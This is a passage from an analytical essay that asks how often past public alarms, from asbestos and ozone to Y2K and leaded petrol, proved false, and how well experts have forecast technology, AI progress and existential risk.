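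4. They used the outcomes of the 26 to predict the outcome of the warming alarm.

In an unpublished manuscript, *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green (2011) reports that none of the forecasts was accurate, and that governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20 of them. Green therefore predicts that the alarm over warming will do harm too.

The list starts with Malthus on famine (1798) and ends with mobile phone masts and cancer (2008). It also includes a feared timber shortage (1865), eugenics (1883), lead in petrol (1928), soil erosion (1934), asbestos (1939), fluoride in drinking water (1945), DDT (1962), the famines Ehrlich predicted (1968), global cooling (1970), passive smoking (1971), *The Limits to Growth* (1972), acid rain (1974), damage to the ozone layer (1985), radon gas in homes (1985), salmonella in eggs (1988), mad cow disease (1996) and mercury in vaccines (2005).

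Green and Armstrong did the coding themselves, each working alone, as Armstrong told a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2011. The written testimony, *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), called the findings preliminary and invited other people to contribute codings. It also called the warming alarm an "anti-scientific political movement", so both coders already had a firm view on the question their codings were supposed to answer. Their codings could still be right, but codings by people who did not know the purpose of the study would have been much stronger evidence.

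A more basic problem is that the scale has no code for a heeded warning. If a government bans a dangerous chemical and the harm doesn't come, the forecast scores 0, just as it would if the chemical had been harmless. Since governments acted on 23 of the 26 alarms, this could affect nearly every case.

### The forecast of no change

Green and Armstrong also made their own temperature forecast. They argued that scientists knew too little about the climate to predict a trend, so the best forecast was no change. In *Forecasting global climate change* (2014), they tested this on the years from 1851 to 1975 against a forecast of 0.03°C of warming a year, taken from the IPCC's reports, and one of 0.01°C of cooling a year. They made forecasts from each year for up to 100 years ahead, which gave 7,550 forecasts of each kind. For 11 to 100 years ahead, the warming forecasts had about eight times the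 average error of the no-change forecasts, and the cooling forecasts had nearly four times.

The test was unfair to the IPCC, which had projected warming of 0.03°C a year for the 21st century under high emissions. Green and Armstrong reasoned that the same rate should apply to the whole period since the Industrial Revolution, because carbon dioxide had been rising exponentially throughout. But the concentration grew only 0.12% a year from 1851 to 1975, from roughly 285 parts per million to 331, and then nearly 0.5% a year to reach about 397 in 2013. Warming depends on the percentage increase, so nobody who accepted the greenhouse effect would have predicted 3°C of warming for the century after 1851. The test also stopped in 1975, just before the warming that the IPCC was trying to explain.

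Green and Armstrong forecast that until 2113 the temperature would stay within half a degree of its 2013 average. The forecast failed in 2024, when the average was more than half a degree above that for 2013, both in the surface records and in the satellite series they had asked people to use. El Niño made 2024 hotter, but their forecast covered every year.

Armstrong was more cautious about short-term forecasts. In 2007 he offered Al Gore a ten-year bet that a forecast of no change in temperature would be more accurate than a forecast of warming, which Gore declined. Armstrong put his own chance of winning at only about 70%, because temperatures vary so much within a decade.

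### Gelman's check of two entries

In a 2013 blog post, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the idea of the study but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". He looked up the two entries he knew something about, electrical wiring and radon.

Green and Armstrong had coded the wiring and radon forecasts as −1, the wrong direction. For wiring, that would mean that power lines protect people from cancer. Gelman thought the consensus was that they have no effect, which should be coded 0. That correction still leaves no accurate forecasts, but the code for radon is a bigger problem. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and Gelman had studied it in the 1990s with Phil Price. A −1 would mean that breathing it at home prevents lung cancer, which a few people believe but most specialists do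 not. Price commented under the post that the right code was probably +1. In 2005, Sarah Darby and colleagues had pooled 13 European studies, with over 7,000 lung cancer patients, and found that the risk rose by about 16% for every 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air.

Gelman also doubted that American radon policy was harmful. The policy consisted mostly of advising people to test their homes and fix those with high levels. He thought the advice could be better, but that it saved lives at a price he guessed most observers would consider reasonable.

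His broader objection matters more for AI. Radon was only supposed to cause some thousands of cancers a year, and comparing it with a threat to whole coasts and countries seemed to him to trivialise the larger danger. He accepted that small risks can help people estimate large ones if the analyst makes the extrapolation explicit. Most of the 26 alarms are about a chemical, a food or a disease. Only about four (Malthus, Ehrlich, *The Limits to Growth* and global cooling) are about anything that might have brought down a civilisation, and three of those are about population and resources. The list therefore provides very little evidence for a base rate for warnings of human extinction.

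Green and Armstrong did not reply in the comments. In their chapter the following year, they gave the same totals and described the effect of radon in homes as "small, or non-existent".

### *Late Lessons* and the 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body that informs governments, was more worried that governments act too late. Its 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings* contains 14 histories of hazards, of which asbestos is typical. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had sharp, glass-like particles and injured the people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when about 3,000 people a year were dying from past exposure.

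The editors chose hazards already known to be harmful, so their collection could not contain a false alarm. They also acknowledged that many of the contributors had strong views. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. The editors did ask industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution. Some recommended the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which lists about 25. The editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, but those who had recommended the list did not think the cases were robust enough.

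The second volume, from 2013, tried to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and checked each against reviews by international bodies, national agencies and scientific journals. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there. The 88 cases divided up like this:

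| Category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone, acid rain, radon |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, electric blankets |
| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, fluoride |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin |

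The other two false positives were the fear that irradiated food would harm people who ate it and an overreaction to a maize disease in 1971.

Swine flu is the most instructive of the four. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as anyone knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated before doctors noticed that some were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government stopped the programme in December, and the epidemic never came.

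The alarm was false, but Hansen and Tickner point out that the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew in March 1976. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread, though others feared that distributing it would then take too long. British researchers had also infected six volunteers and seen only mild symptoms in four. The government could have paid more attention to the adviser's suggestion and the British results. People can act reasonably on an alarm that turns out to be false, so even a perfect count of false alarms would not show how many decisions were foolish.

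Hansen and Tickner never counted the real dangers that governments ignored, so their count cannot support their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with those dangers. Their count of four false positives also depends heavily on their definition. The scare that linked the MMR vaccine to autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, and it led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the share of false alarms from 5% to 17%, although a few of those alarms were about real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. If the 32 undecided cases also turned out to be harmless, the share would be 53%.

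Hansen and Tickner also made it much harder for an alarm to count as false than as real. When they wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic, so almost nothing could satisfy a strict demand for evidence of safety. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) made a related criticism of the first version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that Hansen and colleagues had called risks "real" based on ambiguous statistical associations, or by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. That alone might explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but suggest that the scarcity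 could also come from industries that dismiss real risks on purpose. Both explanations are plausible and could apply to different cases.

### Why neither list gives the true rate

To learn how often alarms are false, a researcher would need a list of all alarms, or a random sample from one, but no such list exists. Green and Armstrong relied on what experts and earlier writers happened to think of, and people tend to remember a warning that came true as a disaster rather than as an alarm. Their list includes passive smoking but omits smoking and the Newfoundland cod fishery, where critics warned in the 1980s that official estimates of the stock were too high. The cod collapsed, and some 30,000 people lost their work when Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

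Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there have been 100 alarms, 60 false and 40 real, and that people asked for examples of "alarms" think of half the false ones but only a twentieth of the real ones. They will name 30 false alarms and 2 real ones, so their list will be 94% false, when the true figure is 60%. A list drawn from known poisons, which is where *Late Lessons* started, will be 0% false.

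Hansen and Tickner took their 88 cases from writers who were trying to prove that regulators overreact, and most came from a handful of books. The list should therefore contain a higher share of false alarms than a representative list would. It can help check whether those writers were right, but it omits every alarm they didn't want to dispute.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of his book of the same name, he used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. Edward Lawless had compiled them in the 1970s, before the outcomes of many of them were known. Mazur judged that 18 (58%) were valid warnings and 13 were not. The cases were all American controversies about threats to health, and Mazur had to judge the outcomes himself. But his figure deserves more weight than Green and Armstrong's 0%, because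 neither he nor Lawless picked cases for how they ended.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false alarms at the time. Warnings were more often true when they reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. Heavily publicised warnings were true about as often as the rest. The AI warning doesn't fit neatly under either kind of source, since many of the people behind it are eminent researchers but the public knows it mainly from open letters and interviews.

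### One alarm, two verdicts

The alarms that appear on both lists make it possible to compare the coders directly:

| Alarm | Green and Armstrong's reason for calling it false | Hansen and Tickner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Scientists understood the causes poorly | Real risk |
| Acid rain | A US research programme found little damage | Real risk |
| Radon in homes | Any effect is small | Real risk |
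| Mercury in fish | Regulators set "safe" levels too low | Real risk |
| Passive smoking | Proper studies found no serious harm | Real risk (lung cancer) |
| Mad cow disease | Few deaths, and the link to beef is unconfirmed | Jury still out |
| Electrical wiring | Thousands of studies found no link | Jury still out |

For acid rain, both pairs of researchers relied on the US National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program. Green and Armstrong reported that it had found little environmental damage and no harm to people. Hansen and Tickner cited its 1996 report, which found that most forests were not known to be harmed but that acid had damaged some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains. These statements are compatible, so whether acid rain was a false alarm depends on whether the alarm was about forests in general or only some forests.

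The coding of asbestos also depends on which forecast is chosen. Green and Armstrong accept that people who worked with some kinds of asbestos got lung cancer more often, but the forecast they call false is of millions of deaths in the general population. They did not code Deane's warning about dusty factories, which was correct. They say Rachel Carson forecast that DDT would cause birds to die out and people to get cancer, and that research supported neither claim. Birds did not die out, but DDT thinned the eggshells of eagles and falcons, and both birds recovered after the United States banned it.

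They come close to describing a heeded warning when they note that soil erosion has slowed as farmers have managed land better. Dust storms were ruining farms across the American plains in the 1930s, and in 1935 Congress set up the Soil Conservation Service to teach farmers those better methods.

If seven of the 26 alarms (soil erosion, asbestos, lead in petrol, passive smoking, acid rain, radon and ozone) were reclassified as real dangers, the share of real dangers would rise from 0% to 27%. The other 19 include some clear false alarms, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism, so a more careful coder would probably still find most of the list false or greatly exaggerated. But a 27% chance of real danger calls for a very different response from no chance at all.

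### The ozone layer

Ozone is the clearest heeded warning on either list. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would become of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in fridges and spray cans:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything and don't dissolve in rain, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine.
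3. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more.
4. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

Green and Armstrong object that the sea releases 400 times as much chlorine as CFCs did at their peak. But sea salt dissolves in rain and falls, so almost none of it reaches the ozone layer. In 1987 scientists flew a research aircraft into the ozone hole over Antarctica and found that ozone dropped steeply just where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction in step 3, rose.

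The European Environment Agency dates the signal for action to 1974. The United States acted against CFCs in spray cans in 1977, Farman's team reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Every country later joined, and production of the gases fell by about 99%. The hole still opens every spring, but it is slowly healing. Scientists expect the ozone there to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

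Nobody can observe the world without the treaty, so researchers have simulated it. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modeled the atmosphere with CFC production growing by 3% a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and the summer sun in a city like Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated the added warming. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and plants damaged by the sun would have absorbed less carbon dioxide. Together these effects made their simulated world about 2.5°C warmer by 2100 than it would have been with the treaty.

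These simulations share a weakness with *The Population Bomb*, because they assume a trend would continue for decades while people watched disaster approach. Somebody would surely have restricted CFCs long before 2065, but they would have been responding to the same warning, later and after more cancers. So the estimates of how much harm the treaty prevented are uncertain, but there is no serious doubt that the danger was real.

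### The Y2K bug

The Y2K bug is a harder case. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. A program calculating a customer's interest from 1999 to 2000 would have subtracted 99 from 0 and got a period of minus 99 years. Some forecasters expected a few billing errors, while others predicted power cuts, bank runs and the breakdown of society.

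Companies and governments spent heavily on repairing the Y2K bug. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong when the date changed. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them were given the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

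Sceptics point to the countries that did much less to prepare for the Y2K bug. Italy started late, and Russia and its neighbours spent so little that the US State Department let embassy staff leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova before New Year. These countries had hardly more trouble than the United States. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending had therefore been unnecessary, and that it would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

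The less prepared countries may instead have avoided serious trouble because they relied less on old computer systems, and because suppliers had already corrected much of the software they did use. They could also copy repairs that others had paid to develop. But many small American firms had done nothing either, and most of them avoided serious trouble too. Quiggin is probably right that much of the money was wasted, though not all of it. When engineers set computers' clocks forward as a test, some payroll and pension programs failed.

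People heeded the Y2K warnings about faulty software, but the predictions that civilisation would end were a false alarm. *Late Lessons* reports that Y2K was suggested as a possible false positive, and someone classifying past alarms would agree if they looked only at the predictions of collapse.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) included Y2K among 20 cases in which people might have acted well ahead of a threat. Rick Korzekwa, who did the research, was looking for precedents for work on AI risk, where people must address a new danger years in advance with little chance to learn from mistakes. He spent about half an hour on each case and found no clear match. Y2K was too easy to fix, even at a late stage. In some other cases, people had seemed to get very little feedback on their preparations but turned out to get enough to help, as they did from earlier hurricanes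 before Hurricane Katrina. This could mean that AI developers will get useful feedback too, or that AI is unusual in not providing it. Korzekwa left the question open, and half an hour per case was too little time to settle it.

### Lead in petrol

In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run more smoothly. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after the compound made them hallucinate. Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well. A government committee reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban but wanted research to continue. For the next forty years, the industry paid for most of that research.

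The geochemist Clair Patterson reopened the question in 1965, when he calculated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Korzekwa considers Patterson a poor example of foresight, because the harm was already happening and the obstacles were mainly political. The United States began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol.

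That fall is good evidence that much of the lead in people's blood came from cars. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined studies of 1,333 children to measure lead's effect on IQ. They estimated that a child with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood had an IQ about 7 points lower than a similar child with 2.4. Children with a lot of lead in their blood also tend to be poorer. The researchers adjusted for this as well as they could, but the exact loss is uncertain. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

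Green and Armstrong list the alarm over leaded petrol as false and state that there is "no scientific evidence" that lead from exhaust was harmful in practice. The European Environment Agency correctly treated it as a warning that governments had missed, and gave it a chapter in the 2013 volume. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, nearly a century after the deaths in New Jersey.

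### Harms that people stopped minding

All these coders assume that people will agree on whether the harm came once the facts are known. In the October 2025 essay *the doomers were right*, the pseudonymous blogger algon33 questions this assumption for a different group of alarms, the old fears about new inventions and customs that people now quote for a laugh. Critics of AI warnings like to cite these fears, and Yann LeCun has compared the fear of AI to an earlier fear of coffee.

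The essay argues that many of the mocked predictions came true. Socrates feared that writing would weaken people's memories, and hardly anyone now can recite an epic poem. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses because he thought people plotted in them, and coffee houses later helped bring about revolutions. Weavers expected machines to take their work, and the number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to a few thousand by the 1860s. Opponents of easier divorce said divorce would become more common, and it did. Later generations don't count these as disasters, because they got used to the losses and valued what they gained in exchange.

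The blogger concedes that the people who raised these alarms got many details wrong and tended to overstate their case. They predicted that coffee houses would destroy society, when it would have been more accurate to predict that rebels would meet there. The essay also offers examples rather than a count, and some are weak. Divorce rates did rise sharply, but in the United States they have been falling since about 1980. A critic can always find something that got worse after an invention and say that a prediction came true.

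Still, the essay identifies an outcome missing from both lists, in which the predicted change happened and people accepted it. Whether such a warning counts as false depends on whose values the coder uses. A weaver who lost his living in 1830 would not have called the warning a false alarm, even if his great-grandchildren could buy cheap shirts.

People could lose control of the future to AI, as some have warned, and get used to it. If they gave up control gradually, in return for comfort and good medicine, their grandchildren might laugh at anyone who had once thought it a catastrophe. A warning of extinction could not come true in this way, because people can only get used to a loss they survive.

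## Scored forecasts by experts, including forecasts about AI

Anyone who counts past alarms has to decide afterwards what each one predicted. A written forecast leaves less room for interpretation, because the forecaster said in advance what would happen and often by when. Forecasters can overstate AI's capability, by expecting it to do more or do it sooner than it does, or its danger, by expecting more harm than it causes. Researchers have scored hundreds of forecasts about what technology would do, but hardly any about the danger of AI.

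### Clarke's own score

Karnofsky, then joint head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked a small firm called Arb Research to score predictions by Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he wanted to test the common view that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He chose these three because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, which avoided picking forecasters already famous for being right.

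Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and ignored their stories. Its scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, leaving out the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
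| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Clarke did slightly better, at 51%, when he predicted only what technology could do, not how it would affect the economy or culture. In 1964 he foresaw that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on earth and do business from Bali as well as from London. But in 1949 he expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. By then, only two landers, both American, had done any lasting work there. In 1960 he imagined huge fusion-powered factories extracting metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century.

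Both misses overstate capability, the opposite of the mistake Clarke mocked in Newcomb and Bickerton. They don't refute his law, which is only about what is possible, and fusion-powered factories may still come. But the misses are a reason not to infer from the law that a technology will arrive within twenty years. Clarke's own predictions of that kind were wrong slightly more often than right.

Karnofsky calls the three records "fine" but acknowledges that there is no benchmark for a good record. Getting half right would be impressive for detailed predictions but poor for questions with two equally likely answers. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave each of those the average time frame of that writer's dated predictions.

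Stricter grading produces far lower scores. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those he could score got more than 10%. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor, got 7% on a list of predictions that other people had cited as proof that he was 86% accurate. Two earlier projects scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They found roughly as many true as false among those for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true among those for 2019. Those projects included a "weakly true" category, which Luu objects to on the grounds that a prediction is either true as written or false.

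Luu also disagrees with Clarke's low opinion of experts as forecasters. The better forecasters Luu found, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject in great detail, while the futurists relied on one or two big ideas and a superficial understanding. However, Luu chose these better forecasters from memory, as Clarke did with his examples of experts who were wrong.

### Forecasts of the weapons of 2020

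*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 predictions from the 1990s about land warfare technology in 2020. The predictions came from five sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists independently scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), skipping subjects they did not know. A technology counted as real if anyone in the world had shown a fully tested prototype, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally.

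The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, and those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. A much stricter study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast for 2010 had to come true between 2004 and 2016. Only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

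Success rates for long-range technology forecasts range from a few percent to nearly 90%, and much of the difference comes from how the forecasts are scored. Kott and Perconti were lenient in accepting a prototype as fulfilling a forecast, but strict about forecasts that something might be possible given enough progress in research, which they reworded as flat statements that it would exist by 2020.

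They also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which they call perhaps their most serious limitation. Their study therefore cannot test Clarke's complaint about failures of imagination.

Forecasts about information technology also did best in Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the steady rate at which computers were already getting cheaper and more powerful in 1967. AI forecasts from the same period did much worse, probably because forecasters could not learn from the trend in computing power how much of it a thinking machine would need, or how to program one.

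### AI forecasts that were too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both men overstated what machines would soon be able to do, but they were looking forward to these advances rather than raising an alarm.

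In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would match human intelligence. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Rode and Fischbeck found a similar pattern in predictions of climate apocalypse, which were always about 21 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts later traced that second finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

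When forecasters keep pushing back a predicted date, we have good reason to distrust them, but the event may still happen. A forecast of "15 to 25 years" made in 1965 was wrong, but the same forecast made in 2010 meant 2025 to 2035, and may well turn out to be right.

Of the early forecasts, critics now quote Hinton's most. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In September, Bolt (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton admits he was wrong about the jobs, and used the admission to argue against AI "doomerism".

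Programs learned to read many kinds of scan well, but radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals still want to hire them. Hinton's mistake is a reason to give less weight to the dates he predicts, and to doubt that an AI that passes a test can replace the person who normally does the work. It has no bearing on whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves, because he was not predicting harm from software that reads X-rays.

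Company leaders have also been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the loudest public predictions about AI and had settled five by August. The prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four misses were Hinton's on radiologists, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for being loud are a very small and unrepresentative sample. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has a larger one, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025.

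### AI forecasts that were too late

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests correcting for this because what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

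| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

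Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

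Todd underestimated progress partly because, he says, he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a model's score has just risen from 1% to 2% in half a year, a forecaster who expects another point every half-year will predict 6% in two years. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will reach 32%. Other forecasts proved too low even sooner. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates people who answered a survey before OpenAI reported its o3 results from those who answered afterwards. The earlier group's median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024, when o3 scored 24%. The later group gave much higher forecasts.

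Todd's collection has weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to include, and he has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030. The forecasts are also far from independent, because a single unexpectedly fast trend would make nearly all of them wrong at once. His headline applies more to tests and revenue than to the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he agrees they were right.

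The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. The group estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its forecasters, has revised his dates repeatedly. In April 2026, he moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group reported that its forecasts had barely changed.

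These forecasts changed a great deal in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

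Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR thinks that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they conclude that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which is about 2^0.8. But METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and for that range the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4.

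These forecasts are too new to score, but an earlier one can be scored. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 by November. If METR is right, the group most often accused of exaggerating AI's speed had underestimated it. That is also a reason for caution about the group's new dates, which come partly from an adjusted version of the same model.

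Todd's results and METR's estimate are evidence about whether powerful AI is near. Sceptics who were relaxed about AI because it seemed decades away now have much less reason to be. The evidence does far less to undermine the view that powerful AI will be controllable, since none of these forecasts was about control.

### The 2022 extinction tournament

The best attempt to compare forecasts of capability and danger is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts and debated them for months, but mostly failed to change one another's minds.

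The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median expert gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

Nobody can score those answers, but participants also answered questions with earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had an outcome by 2025. Four were about AI tests, and the table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

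| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The experts had expected faster progress and were closer to the truth. But they also expected faster progress in green technology, where they were further off than the superforecasters, and this counts against trusting their 3% forecast for extinction more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that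 year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

Over all 38 questions about the near future, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Green and Armstrong's no-change forecast did badly on temperature, but the no-change rule did well here, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. A forecaster can earn an excellent short-term score by predicting every year that no disaster will come, so that score is of little use for judging the risk of a disaster that would need to happen only once.

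Accuracy in forecasting AI capabilities doesn't carry over to forecasting harm, because forecasting harm requires different knowledge. To predict next year's score on a mathematics test, a forecaster can extend the trend from the last few years. To predict harm, the forecaster also has to know what the AI will try to do, who will use it, what access people will give it and whether anyone can stop it. Climate scientists had the same trouble when they moved from predicting temperature to predicting flood damage, even though they had records of past floods.

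In 2023 the institute paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 who were sceptical. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that very powerful AI would exist by 2100. But the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction by then, more than 150 times the median sceptic's 0.12%.

AI capability and danger are connected, because weak AI can do little harm and faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. So a person who underestimated how fast AI would improve should probably raise their estimate of the danger a little, though how much depends on why they thought the danger was low. Someone who thought AI was a century away should raise it a lot, while someone who expected AI to be both powerful and obedient should barely change it.

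### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

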